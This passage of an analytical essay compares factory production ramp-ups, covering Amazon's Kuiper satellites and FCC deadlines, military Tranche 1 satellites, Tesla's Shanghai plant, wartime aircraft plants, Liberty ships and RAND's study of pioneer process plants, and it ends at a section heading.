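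Amazon never said when it would reach five satellites a day, so any delay in reaching that rate can't be measured, but it did give dates for other steps. It expected to ship its first production satellites in the summer of 2024, launch them in the fourth quarter and begin serving customers in 2025. Engadget's *Amazon's Starlink rival Project Kuiper is reportedly way behind schedule* reported that production started only towards the end of 2024. The first 27 satellites launched on April 28, 2025, and in October 2026 Amazon still said service was weeks away.

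The early delay came largely from the design. Amazon launched two prototypes twelve months late, then spent another nine months on what it called unexpected re-engineering, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Wants More Time to Hit LEO Launch Milestone* (2026). It changed every system on board, including the antennas, processors, solar panels, thrusters and laser links. The prototypes flew in late 2023 and the factory opened in April 2024, so Amazon was probably still redesigning the satellite when the factory opened, which was a mild case of concurrency.

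In April 2025 Bloomberg, citing three unnamed people, reported that Amazon had finished only a few dozen satellites more than a year into its manufacturing programme. Slashdot excerpted the report in *Amazon's Starlink Rival Struggles To Ramp Up Satellite Production*. An Amazon spokesperson replied that manufacturing was on track to support service later that year, but the unnamed sources proved more accurate.

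Rockets don't explain all of Amazon's delay. The Space Review pointed out that the Atlas V, which carried the first satellites, was a mature rocket with few other flights left to make, so Amazon could probably have launched more satellites sooner if they had been ready.

Amazon's factory took six months to make its first 27 satellites but was making 27 a week by October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away*. Production sped up partly because Amazon borrowed testing methods from consumer electronics and shortened some checks from weeks to hours.

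Shorter tests greatly reduce the number of test stands a plant needs. A plant that finishes 27 satellites a week needs 81 stands if each satellite spends three weeks on one. If the test takes six hours, one stand running day and night can handle 28 satellites a week. A real plant runs several different tests and needs some spare capacity, but shorter tests would still save a great deal of floor space and equipment.

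A rate of 27 satellites a week meets the promise of five a day if only weekdays count, since it works out to 5.4 per weekday but 3.9 per calendar day. It is 90% of the 30 a week that Amazon gave as the plant's capacity in March 2026.

### Built and launched

Amazon seems to have built 27 satellites a week only in short bursts. By mid-March 2026 it had built at least 410, including more than 200 already launched and another 200 or more stacked for launch. The total built reached 1,000 in early October, so Amazon averaged at most about 20 a week over those 29 weeks.

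Amazon deliberately slowed its satellite production line. It said in March that it had adjusted its weekly targets to match the rockets available (see table).

| Date | Built | Launched | Waiting on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | A few dozen | 27 | A few dozen at most |
| Mid-March 2026 | At least 410 | More than 200 | More than 200 |
| Early October 2026 | 1,000 | 396 | About 600 |
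| Early December 2026 | At least 1,080 | More than 400 | Probably over 600 |

At some point in 2025, Amazon's bottleneck moved from making satellites to launching them. "My biggest problem now is not the satellites, it's launch," an Amazon executive named Freeman said that year, in remarks that Alta Grove reposted.

Amazon had tried to protect itself by booking launches with several companies. But three of the rockets it chose, Ariane 6, Vulcan and New Glenn, were new and had flown a total of five times by May 2025. Each was still ramping up, so all three were likely to be late at the same time. In 2026 a nozzle fault grounded Vulcan, and a New Glenn exploded on its pad in May.

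The 600 satellites on the ground in October equaled about 22 weeks of output at 27 a week, or 15 full loads for a Vulcan carrying 40. They tie up money and may go out of date. Tim Farrar, an analyst quoted by Broadband Breakfast, doubted that Amazon was wise to launch 3,200 satellites of the current design when it could move to a more competitive one.

SpaceX designs, builds and launches its own Starlink satellites, and has built them much faster. Starlink grew from more than 7,000 working satellites in May 2025 to more than 10,000 in orbit a year later, according to The Space Review and GeekWire. That is a net gain of nearly 60 a week, and SpaceX must have built more than that because it also replaces old satellites.

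### The licence deadline

Amazon's late start also put its licence at risk. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the use of radio frequencies, approved the constellation in July 2020. It required Amazon to have half of the 3,236 satellites (later 3,232) in orbit and working by July 30, 2026, and all of them by July 30, 2029. Such deadlines are meant to stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use. A company that misses the first deadline normally loses the right to launch more satellites.

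On January 30, 2026, Amazon asked the FCC to move the halfway deadline to July 2028 or waive it. It had launched 180 satellites and estimated that it would have about 700 in orbit by the end of July. It launched 216 of the expected 520 more, so it had 396 in orbit at the deadline, about a quarter of the 1,616 required. The forecast covered only six months, and Amazon already had hundreds of finished satellites in storage, so it missed the forecast almost entirely because of the rockets.

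The FCC had already answered on June 5, in *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026). It let Amazon keep launching after July but kept the 2029 deadline and required the company to forfeit a bond if it missed the halfway mark. The FCC reasoned that a company short of rockets is not hoarding frequencies. It also wanted American customers to have a second large provider of broadband from low orbit, since SpaceX was the only one.

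SpaceX had objected to the request and wanted the late satellites moved to a later licensing round, where they would have to work around systems with earlier rights. It did not ask the FCC to stop Amazon from launching. The FCC adopted a temporary version of SpaceX's proposal. Satellites that Amazon launches after July 30, 2026 lose their priority until March 30, 2028, or until half the constellation is working, if that comes first. Amazon can also regain priority on October 30, 2027 by certifying that it has built all 1,616 satellites and booked enough launches for them.

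Amazon controls the part of the job that counts toward this last condition. At 27 satellites a week, the factory would finish its 1,616th around mid-March 2027, seven months before the deadline.

The 2029 deadline is much harder. In early December 2026, Amazon still had about 2,800 satellites to launch in 139 weeks, or roughly 20 a week. At 40 satellites per rocket, that requires about 27 launches a year. Amazon made 11 launches in its first year and planned just over 20 for its second. At its October rate, the factory could finish building the whole constellation by about May 2028, more than a year before the deadline.

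Outsiders can check very little of this production record. Anyone can count the satellites that reach orbit, and the number launched sets a minimum for the number built. The public depends on what Amazon chooses to announce for any count above that. The company did not release pictures of its production satellites before the first launch, and it had the launch company end its webcast early. The FCC may ask for documents or an inspection to support Amazon's certification of how many satellites it has built, but Amazon can ask to keep that evidence confidential.

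The announcements are imprecise. On December 2, Amazon (2026) said it had completed more than a third of its first-generation satellites, which means at least 1,078. If Amazon had kept building 27 a week since its 1,000th, it would have had about 1,210. That total would fit the statement, but so would an average of only ten a week since October.

Amazon plans to build a plant at the Port of Seattle that should more than triple its production capacity, to over 90 satellites a week if the starting point is 30. The day after revealing the plant, Amazon (2026) announced 120 more launches on New Glenn, from 2029, for more than 5,000 next-generation satellites. At 90 a week, the factory could build 5,000 in about 13 months, and New Glenn would have to fly about twice a week to keep pace. Amazon may want the extra capacity for other satellites and other rockets, but on these figures the factory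 would again build satellites much faster than Amazon launches them.

### Tranche 1 and the missing laser terminals

The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, buys satellites that carry military data and track missiles. It orders them from several manufacturers at once, in batches called tranches that are planned for every two years. In February 2022, it ordered 42 of Tranche 1's data-carrying satellites from each of three companies: York Space Systems, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Other orders covered missile tracking.

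The SDA set launch dates for the tranche, not a daily factory rate. It planned the first launch for September 2024. In March 2025 it moved the date to the third quarter of 2025, as Payload reported, and the first 21 satellites flew that September. The launch slipped twelve months, a stretch factor of about 1.4 measured from the date of the orders.

Laser terminals were one of the main causes. A terminal sends data to another satellite on a narrow beam of light, and must keep the beam on its target while both satellites travel at more than seven kilometres a second. The links let a satellite pass its data around the world without waiting for a ground station. The SDA ordered terminals from multiple vendors, which makes it less dependent on any one of them but requires each vendor's terminals to work with the others'. GAO warned that this adds complexity to an already difficult technology (DefenseScoop,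 2025).

The second group of 21 satellites, built by Lockheed, launched on October 15, 2025 with three terminals each instead of four, or 63 instead of 84 in total, according to ISS Tracker's *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagons proliferated constellation*. The satellites still work, but they can carry less data between them and have fewer routes for sending it. No one is going to add the missing terminals in orbit, whereas the military can fit a radar to an F-35 years after delivery.

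Someone reading one supplier's announcement would have seen little sign of this. In December 2023 the German company Tesat said it had delivered terminals for 42 of Lockheed's Tranche 1 satellites, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. Tesat supplied 42 terminals for the group that flew in October 2025, or two per satellite. So Tesat could have delivered all the terminals it owed for a satellite that still needed two more.

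Encryption devices were late too. A military satellite that carries secret data needs devices approved by the National Security Agency, so a manufacturer can't simply buy a substitute from another company.

The manufacturers also had more development to do than the SDA had expected, which added to the delay. The agency had cited commercial products already on the market as evidence that its technology was ready. But GAO found that the Tranche 1 contractors' commercial satellite bodies and flight software needed "significant, unplanned development and upgrades", according to Space4Peace's *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program*. A company's production rate for its standard satellite is a poor guide to how soon it can build a heavily modified one.

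GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025) found that the SDA had not yet fully demonstrated its laser links in space, although it was already buying later tranches. GAO recommended demonstrating a minimum version of the technology in each tranche before the next launches. In January 2026, GAO's *Space Development Agency Should Be More Realistic and Transparent About Risks* (2026) still judged the agency at risk of not delivering its missile-tracking capability as planned.

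Delays like these reduce the size of the fleet as well as postponing its start, because each tranche has to be replaced about five years after launch. With a new tranche every two years, an average of 2.5 would be in orbit. If the gap grew to three years, the average would fall to about 1.7. The fleet would then have a third fewer satellites, even if the factories eventually delivered every one they promised.

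## Ramps that went fast: Tesla in Shanghai and American wartime production

Some factories reach their planned rate on time or early, and how they do it helps to explain why others don't. Tesla opened its second Model 3 factory, in Shanghai, far sooner than it had first forecast. During the Second World War, the largest American shipyards cut the time they took to build a cargo ship from about eight months to about five weeks. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was slower than the average new American aircraft plant of its time, despite a similar reputation for speed.

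### Tesla's second Model 3 factory

In August 2018 Tesla expected the first cars from Shanghai in about three years. The plant would start with a capacity of roughly 250,000 cars a year and grow to 500,000. Crews broke ground in early January 2019, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Ten months later the plant was building complete Model 3s on a trial basis, according to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019). The first cars came about 15 months after the August forecast instead of 36, a stretch factor of 0.4.

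That figure somewhat overstates Tesla's speed. By late October 2018 the company had brought its plan forward and aimed to do part of its Model 3 production in China during 2019, so it was on time by the newer forecast, not two years early. The plant was also smaller than the one in the August forecast, with an installed capacity in October 2019 of 150,000 cars a year, or 3,000 a week for 50 weeks.

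Tesla reported in its production release of January 3, 2020 that the plant had built just under 1,000 cars fit for sale and had shown that it could run at more than 3,000 a week. This was a burst rate, and it left out battery packs, which the plant had begun to make only in late December. The sustained rate was not far behind, though. In 2020 Tesla sold roughly 137,000 Shanghai-built Model 3s in China, or about 2,600 a week, even though the pandemic closed the plant for part of the winter. That is just over 90% of the capacity it had at the start of the year. (Tesla added more during 2020, so a stricter comparison would give a lower share.)

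Tesla had been building Model 3s in Fremont for about a year and a half when construction began in Shanghai, so its engineers already knew how long each job took and which machines tended to stop the line.

Tesla built a simpler version of the Fremont line in Shanghai rather than an exact copy, as Intel would have done. It put the investment per unit of capacity at about 65% less than for its American Model 3 production system. Sixth Tone misreported this as a 65% cut in the cost of the cars. Some of the saving probably came from cheaper construction in China. But Tesla also forecast a saving of about 50% on its new Model Y line in Fremont, where it was using lessons from the Shanghai design, and Chinese building costs can't explain that.

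Shanghai also initially avoided the worst bottleneck of the first ramp, battery module production. The plant did not make its own battery packs until late December, so the earlier cars must have used packs from elsewhere, and Tesla's module lines in Nevada had been running at a high rate for more than a year. Only about 30% of the parts came from China at first, though Tesla raised the share during 2020. Many of the other suppliers had already been through their own ramps for Fremont, so local sourcing did more to lower the car's cost than to speed up the start.

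The Chinese government helped by changing its rules in 2018 to let foreign carmakers fully own their factories, and Tesla expected to fund much of the plant with local loans. Approval also came about when Tesla needed it. The central government cleared the company to make cars in China on October 17, 2019, according to TechNode (2019), though Tesla still had to complete its licence before it could increase production and deliver cars. The factory took ten months to build, and a slower regulator could have left it idle for another ten.

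### How long wartime aircraft plants took

In 1940 the United States began building dozens of aircraft factories, and the government paid for most of them. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives average times from the start of work to full operation.

| Project | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
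| Switching a running plant to a different aircraft | 28 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 months |

Expanding a running plant took about a third less time than starting a new one. Switching a running plant to another aircraft saved only three months, even though the building, the managers and much of the workforce were already there. Most of the time evidently went into making tools for a particular aircraft and learning to build it, and an existing building helped little with either. Plants lost less output during a switch than the table suggests, because they usually kept making the old aircraft while preparing for the new one.

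William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who led much of the industrial build-up, had expected about 36 months, with 18 to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. By that standard the average plant was slightly early, but the plants usually delivered later than their own schedules called for. The official history attributes these delays to poor management and to shortages of materials and labour, and rules out a lack of factory space. In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less, about 21 months after the government signed the contracts to build them.

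Money could not have been the main constraint, since the government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. More than half of the airframe weight produced from 1940 to 1944 came from twelve large prewar plants that their owners greatly extended.

### Willow Run and one bomber an hour

Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, sketched the Willow Run plant on hotel notepaper in one night. He proposed a mile-long building that would produce a B-24 bomber every hour. Each B-24 had four engines and more than 300,000 rivets. In a memoir passage that the consultancy Strategos reproduces, he recalled that the plant "came through on schedule".

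The dates don't support this very well. Ford won its contract in March 1941 and promised a first flight for May 1942, which it achieved on May 15, according to Business Insider. But no bomber came off the assembly line until October 1, according to Assembly Magazine, so the May aircraft can't have tested the line. (Washington Examiner's *Up from the Ashes* puts the first bomber in September.) By the end of December the plant had assembled 56 bombers, about three days' output at the target rate with 18 working hours a day.

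Ford's methods worked best when the design stayed the same. Aircraft makers usually shaped aluminium sheet with soft metal dies, but Ford chose hard steel ones, which were more precise and lasted longer, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn. Steel dies are worth making only if the factory uses them to press thousands of identical parts, and the government kept changing the B-24. Each change required slow, costly alterations to the line. Critics renamed the plant "Will it Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited twice. Ford's managers blamed the design changes, but they did not persuade Truman.

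Ford also had no finished process to copy. Consolidated, the company that designed the B-24, was building about one a day in San Diego, but its blueprints did not suit mass production. Some were missing and others contradicted each other, which Consolidated could manage because its experienced workers filled in the gaps. Ford's engineers redrew the whole aircraft, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

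Few of Ford's new workers had built an aircraft before, and many did not stay long. The plant was far from Detroit at a time of fuel and tyre rationing, housing nearby was scarce, and the armed forces were drafting young men. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. When workers leave that fast, a factory has to keep training new people for the same jobs, and its labour hours per unit fall more slowly than would be expected from its cumulative output.

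The government could have made Ford's work much easier by freezing the design, but the official history argues that combat and aircraft technology moved too quickly for that, and that mass-producing the models of 1940 might have been disastrous. Instead, factories built aircraft to a somewhat outdated design and sent them to separate modification centres for the latest changes. The Army Air Forces spent more than $75 million on 19 of these centres. The work there was very inefficient, and in one case crews worked 8,000 hours to modify an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. As with the F-35, factory output overstated how many aircraft were ready for combat.

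Willow Run reached its target in April 1944, when it produced 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or one every 62 minutes. The plant worked two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so by the calendar it finished one about every 95 minutes. (Another page from the same museum, The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, dates the hourly rate to March.)

Willow Run reached full output 37 months after the contract, against an average of 31 for new assembly plants. It produced its first bomber after about 18 months, the same as the average plant, so the delay came between the first bomber and full output. The comparison is slightly unfair to Willow Run because the average includes fighter plants, which were quicker to start.

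Once the plant was working, it produced more airframe weight in 1944 than any other American factory, and the cost of a B-24 fell from $379,000 to $216,000. Ford was preparing to build 650 a month when the government cut the order, because the air war was shifting to Japan and needed the larger B-29. From early September 1944 to June 1945, Willow Run averaged about 280 B-24s a month, including kits of parts for other factories to assemble.

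### Liberty ships

Liberty ships were plain cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design. Between 1941 and 1945, sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of the standard version. Workers welded large sections on land, and cranes lifted them onto the ways, the sloping berths where hulls were assembled. The number of ways limited a yard's output, so moving work off them let the yard launch more ships from each one. Welding was also easier on land, where workers could turn a plate to a convenient angle.

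The economist Peter Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives figures for the four largest yards.

| Yard | Days for first ship | Days for last ship | Record | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 7 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 28 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
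| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 20 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

The Richmond shipyard built one Liberty ship in seven days as a publicity stunt, and its next fastest took 25 days. Sustained output was still impressive. Calship delivered 336 Liberty ships in the 26 months between its first and its last, or one every 2.4 days.

Economists long treated these yards as the clearest proof of learning by doing. In 1965 Leonard Rapping fitted a formula in which a yard's monthly output depended on its number of ways, its labour hours and the number of ships it had already built. On average, output from the same ways and labour was about 17% higher with each doubling of the number of ships built. Robert Lucas called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of" on on-the-job productivity gains.

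Thompson objected that the number of ways hardly changed while the equipment around them changed greatly. The first two authorisations for Calship, which covered fourteen ways and their supporting facilities, came to $9.1 million, about a third of what the government eventually approved for the yard. Later money paid for a larger prefabrication plant, automatic welding equipment and stronger cranes. The government approved some of this later money after the yard had laid 19 keels and more after it had laid 50.

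This matters because a yard's equipment grew along with its total of finished ships. Suppose workers learn nothing, but a yard has 41% more equipment each time its total doubles, and output rises with the 0.4 power of equipment. Output then rises by about 15% per doubling (1.41^0.4 ≈ 1.15). If equipment is left out of the formula, that 15% looks like the effect of experience, and it is nearly all of Rapping's 17%.

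One reply is that the new equipment was itself a product of learning, since managers who had built fifty ships knew which cranes they needed. Thompson answers that the major investments came straight after the government enlarged its orders. Calship had a contract for 31 ships in early 1941 and received orders for 24 more that April and another 109 in January 1942, just after the United States entered the war. The timing suggests that bigger orders prompted the spending, but experience may well have guided the yards' choice of machines.

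Calship also laid its first keel in May 1941, while much of the yard was still under construction. Thompson estimates that low productivity on the first dozen or so ships accounts for perhaps half of the wartime productivity growth. Some of the fall in labour hours per ship therefore came from finishing the yards.

In the 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that learning explained almost none of the gain. He softened this in the version published in 2001, still crediting new capital with much of the gain but leaving a real role for experience. The milder claim is easier to accept because the effects of experience and equipment are so hard to separate. The difference matters to anyone planning a ramp, since a company can buy cranes as soon as it has the money but has to build ships to gain experience.

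### Cracked hulls

More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, and some ships broke up. Thompson blames poor supervision and bad welds by workers whose pay rewarded speed, and finds that ships from more productive periods were more likely to crack. Engineers also blamed the sharp corners of the hatches, where stress built up, and steel that turned brittle in cold water. Cracks could spread from plate to plate in a welded hull because it lacked the riveted seams that could have stopped them.

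Part of the measured productivity gain therefore came from lower quality, because the formulas counted a ship with weak welds the same as a sound one. The trade may still have been worthwhile, because if the yards had halved their output to weld more carefully, the Allies would have had far fewer working ships than they did, even excluding every ship that cracked. A peacetime buyer of airliners could not accept anything like that failure rate.

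### Copying a working line and starting a new one

The three cases differ most in how much of the work someone had already done elsewhere.

| | Tesla Shanghai | Calship | Willow Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product already in volume production | Yes | No | About one a day, largely by hand |
| Working process to copy | Yes, and simplify | No | No |
| Design held steady | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Buyers and finance | Strong demand, local loans | US government | US government |
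| Construction start to high output | About 12 months, for a burst rate | About 30 months, for its record building time | About 37 months, for one bomber an hour |

Shanghai and Calship both had a stable design, plenty of capital and buyers for everything they could make. Willow Run had the capital and the buyer but not the stable design, and it was the slowest of the three. Calship had to invent much of its process, so even with a simple ship and a wartime budget it needed about two and a half years to reach its best building time. Only Shanghai started with a process that already worked, and it was more than twice as fast as either of the others.

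A first-of-its-kind factory has no record of which machines break down, no staff who have already run the same line, and no suppliers who have already made the same parts at the necessary rate, even if it has generous funding, a helpful government and waiting customers. Its design is also likely to change, because the first units reveal faults in the product as well as in the factory. Tesla's Nevada module line, Boeing's first 787s and Amazon's satellite plant were all in this position.

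A second factory gets these things from the first only if it makes nearly the same product. During the war, switching a running plant to a different aircraft took an average of 28 months, while expanding one that kept its aircraft took 21, which suggests that changing the product adds about seven months. A company that redesigns its product for every new factory would therefore lose much of the speed that Tesla gained in Shanghai.

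## What the cases share, where they differ and how typical they are

The table compares the late ramps with Tesla's Shanghai plant, which, unlike most of them, began with a production line that already worked. It uses sustained rates where the published figures allow, and the sixth column gives the share of its target that each factory sustained at the latest count.

| Target | Forecast made, date promised | Reached | Slip | Stretch factor | Share of target sustained | Main cause |
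|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, 5,000 a week | August 2017, for the end of 2017 | June 2019 | 18 months | 4.6 | 132% in late 2019 | Untested process |
| Tesla Model 3, 10,000 a week | August 2017, for 2018 | Not by the end of 2019 | Over 12 months | Over 1.7 | 66% in late 2019 | Delay to the first 5,000, then lower spending |
| Boeing 787, first delivery | April 2004, for May 2008 | September 2011 | 40 months | 1.8 | Does not apply | Supplier shortages |
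| Boeing 787, 109 deliveries | October 2007, for the end of 2009 | End of 2013 | 48 months | 2.8 | Does not apply | Supplier shortages, design fixes |
| Boeing 787, ten a month | August 2009, for late 2013 | End of 2013 | None | 1.0 | 140% in 2019, 80% in late 2026 | On time; weak demand and quality holds later |
| F-35, approval for full-rate production | October 2001, for 2012 | March 2024 | 12 years | 2.1 | 85% of 156 jets a year | Unfinished design and testing |
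| OneWeb, two satellites a day | July 2019, no date | No public record | Unknown | Unknown | A quarter to a third | Bankruptcy, few orders |
| Amazon, five satellites a day | Mid-2024, no date | October 2026, in its best weeks | Unknown | Unknown | At most two-thirds in 2026 | Redesign, then a lack of rockets |
| Tranche 1 satellites, first launch | February 2022, for September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months | 1.4 | Does not apply | Supplier shortages |
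| Tesla Shanghai, first cars | August 2018, for about August 2021 | Late 2019 | 21 months early | 0.4 | Just over 90% of initial capacity | Early; process already proven |

Of the eight targets with a promised date, six were met late, one on time and one early. The median stretch factor is a little under 2. This figure deserves little weight because two of the eight rows describe the same car, three describe the same aircraft, and half are for a milestone such as a first delivery, not a production rate.

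A late ramp did not always lead to a low final rate. By the end of 2019, Tesla was building Model 3s at a rate a third higher than the target it had missed.

The shortest forecast has the largest stretch factor. Boeing promised more than four years ahead that it would build ten aircraft a month. If it had also reached its target 18 months late, its stretch factor would have been only about 1.3. A stretch factor from a long forecast therefore can't simply be applied to a short one.

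### What slowed each factory

Four kinds of trouble slowed these factories: relying on a process that nobody had run at the planned speed, starting production before the design was finished, receiving too few parts from suppliers, and having to stop deliveries because of a quality fault or a missing certificate. The next table gives a rough judgement of how much each mattered. It counts rockets as a supply that Amazon buys.

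| Cause | Model 3 | 787 up to 2013 | 787 since 2020 | F-35 | Amazon satellites | Tranche 1 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested process | Main | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Unfinished design | Little | Some | Little | Main | Main until 2025 | Some |
| Supplier shortage | Some | Main | Some | Some | Main since 2025 | Main |
| Quality or certification hold | Little | Some | Main | Some | Little | Some |

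The source of the delays depended largely on who did the work. Tesla did most of the difficult steps itself and had trouble with its own machines, while Boeing and the Space Development Agency waited for parts they had bought from suppliers.

One cause can also hide another. The military's refusal to accept F-35s was formally a hold, but an unfinished design caused it, and it probably drew attention away from Lockheed's shortages of other parts.

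A fifth cause is that companies sometimes promise a date that suits investors or customers, which makes a ramp later than promised without slowing the factory. A plant that will take 24 months regardless has a stretch factor of 2.0 if its owner promises 12 months and 1.2 if its owner promises 20. Tesla wanted buyers for its shares, and Boeing wanted airlines to order an aircraft that did not exist yet. But outsiders usually see only the published forecast, not the one the engineers gave their managers, so they can't easily tell a date chosen to please from an honest mistake. The best evidence comes from cost estimates for chemical plants, where researchers did see the internal figures. Managers sometimes sent an estimate back as too high, and the reduced version was usually even further below the real cost than the original.

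### A car every two minutes and an aircraft every three days

A factory making 5,000 Model 3s a week around the clock finishes one every two minutes, while Boeing, making ten 787s a month, finishes one every three days. Tesla loses 30 cars of output when production stops for an hour, but Boeing's mechanics can usually make up a lost hour within the week. A car plant therefore depends heavily on machines that hardly ever stop, whereas an aircraft plant depends more on having every part and enough people who know the job.

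Tesla also gets far more practice because its line is faster. If labour per unit falls by 16% with each doubling of output, as it did for jet engines, it halves between unit 100 and unit 1,600. Tesla could build those 1,500 units in about two days at its target rate, while Boeing would need twelve and a half years at ten aircraft a month.

On that arithmetic the Model 3 should have ramped far faster than the 787, but the two took a similar number of months. Tesla took 23 months from its first deliveries to its first quarter above 5,000 cars a week. Boeing took about 28 months from its first delivery to ten aircraft a month, though its workers had a four-year head start. Tesla's target rate was about 2,000 times Boeing's. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took around 19 months to go from its first aircraft to its full rate.

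A likely explanation is that these factories were held back by the time it took to fix faults, rather than by too little repetition. Engineers have to find a fault, then design, order, install and test a new tool, which takes weeks or months however many units the line makes in the meantime.

The two products also differ in whether they need outside approval. American carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla could change a part and keep shipping. Boeing could not restart 787 deliveries in 2022 until the regulator agreed.

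### Famous because they went badly

These cases don't show how often ramps are late. The Model 3, the 787 and the F-35 are famous partly because their ramps went badly, and they are easy to study because reporters, auditors and shareholders' lawyers then documented what happened. Factories that reach their planned production rate on schedule leave much less of a public record.

The effect can be strong. Suppose 25 of 100 factory ramps go badly, and journalists closely follow 20 of those but only four of the 75 that go well. In the coverage, 20 of 24 ramps, or 83%, went badly, compared with 25% of all ramps.

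The selection also favours unusually fast ramps, since Tesla's Shanghai plant and the Liberty shipyards are famous for their speed. The table includes only companies that got as far as making their product in quantity, because a start-up that runs out of money before its line works leaves no production series to analyse. The cases are therefore good evidence of how ramps go wrong, but poor evidence of how often they do.

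### RAND's 43 process plants

A better estimate needs a sample that nobody picked for its failures. Merrow, Phillips and Myers assembled one at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). The US Department of Energy paid for the work to learn what to expect from plants that would make fuel from coal and shale. Too few of those existed, so RAND studied plants that made chemicals, refinery products and minerals in a continuous flow.

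Thirty-four companies supplied usable data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, including output records for 43 of them. Most of the plants were only a few years old. The companies chose the plants themselves, but RAND asked them to pick plants with some new technology and not to pick a plant only because its cost or output had strayed far from the plan.

RAND measured each plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a share of its design capacity (the industry's name for stated capacity). Starting at month 7 gives the owner half a year to fix ordinary early problems. Owners usually assumed 85 to 95% in their financial plans. The average plant reached 72%, and 22 of the 43 fell short of 85%. Nearly a quarter produced half their design output or less, and owners later lowered the official capacity of many of these plants.

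(The study's text also gives an average of about 63% for months 7 to 9, with only a marginal gain afterwards. That can't produce 72% for the half-year, so the 63% probably belongs to months 4 to 6.)

The study also gives a rough stretch factor of two. Owners had planned an average of about three and a half months for start-up, and it took seven on average. This factor covers only the last stage of each project, after construction, and because it is a ratio of two averages, it doesn't show how widely the plants differed.

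### Which plants fell short

Merrow and colleagues then looked for features that would have predicted each plant's output. Their best formula has four:

P = 85.77 − 9.69N + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91S

P is output in months 7 to 12 as a percentage of design capacity. N is the number of process steps that no commercial plant had used before. B is the percentage of the heat and mass balance equations that rest on data from earlier plants and not on theory. These equations describe how much material and energy flows into and out of each step, and engineers need them to size the equipment. W is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble waste handling gave them during development. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

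A regression of this kind should give the average output for a plant with average features. Those averages are 1.72 new steps, 54% of the balances known, a waste rating of 2.0 and 35% of plants handling solids. With these values the formula gives 72.4%, and the true average is 72%, so the printed coefficients are consistent with the data.

For a worked example, take a plant that processes crushed ore and has three new steps, and then a second plant that copies it.

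| | First plant | Effect on output | Copy | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 85.77 | | 85.77 |
| New steps | 3 | −29.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Balances known from earlier plants | 30% | +9.90 | 90% | +29.70 |
| Waste rating | 3 | −12.36 | 1 | −4.12 |
| Solids | Yes | −17.91 | Yes | −17.91 |
| Predicted output | | 36% | | 93% |

About half of the 57-point difference comes from the new steps, and most of the rest from better knowledge of the flows. The typical error is about nine points, so the first plant might well run at 27% or 45%. The formula also fails at the extremes. It predicts 119% of capacity for a liquids plant with no unknowns and no waste problems, and slightly below zero for a solids plant with five new steps, no known balances and the worst waste rating.

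Larger plants did no worse than smaller ones. The total number of steps also made no difference once the formula included the number of new steps, which suggests that proven steps seldom fail. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, and the others averaged 66%. The multiplication that makes long production chains fragile therefore matters mostly when many steps are unreliable, and a long chain of mature machines can run well.

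The number of new steps also predicted output much better than their share of the plant's cost did. A cheap step can stop a plant as completely as an expensive one. Tesla's parts lifters, Boeing's fasteners and the missing laser terminals on military satellites are all consistent with this finding.

Plants that handled solids averaged 49%, against 84% for those that handled liquids and gases. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers had weaker theories and instruments for solids, which makes it hard to apply experience from one plant to the next. Car and aircraft factories also handle solids, but that is weak grounds for subtracting 18 points from them, because a stamped door panel behaves far more predictably than crushed shale.

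The four features account for about 90% of the variation in output, a remarkably high share that probably overstates the formula's accuracy. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. RAND tried many of the roughly 400 items of data it had collected on each plant before settling on these four, and with 43 plants some items will fit well by chance. The study did not test the formula on plants outside the sample. Engineers also rated the waste trouble after the plants had started, and those at a failing plant may have remembered its development as harder than it was.

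The sample is not typical of all factories either, because RAND asked for plants that used new technology. Most plants that a chemical company builds are fairly standard, and the study's figure for plants without new steps suggests that these usually do well. This partly explains why companies kept making optimistic forecasts, since their ordinary plants met them. Merrow and colleagues found no improvement in forecasts or output over the dozen or so years that the plants covered. Many companies kept poor records of past projects, and after a failure they tended to blame circumstances that would not recur.

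### McNulty's start-up curves

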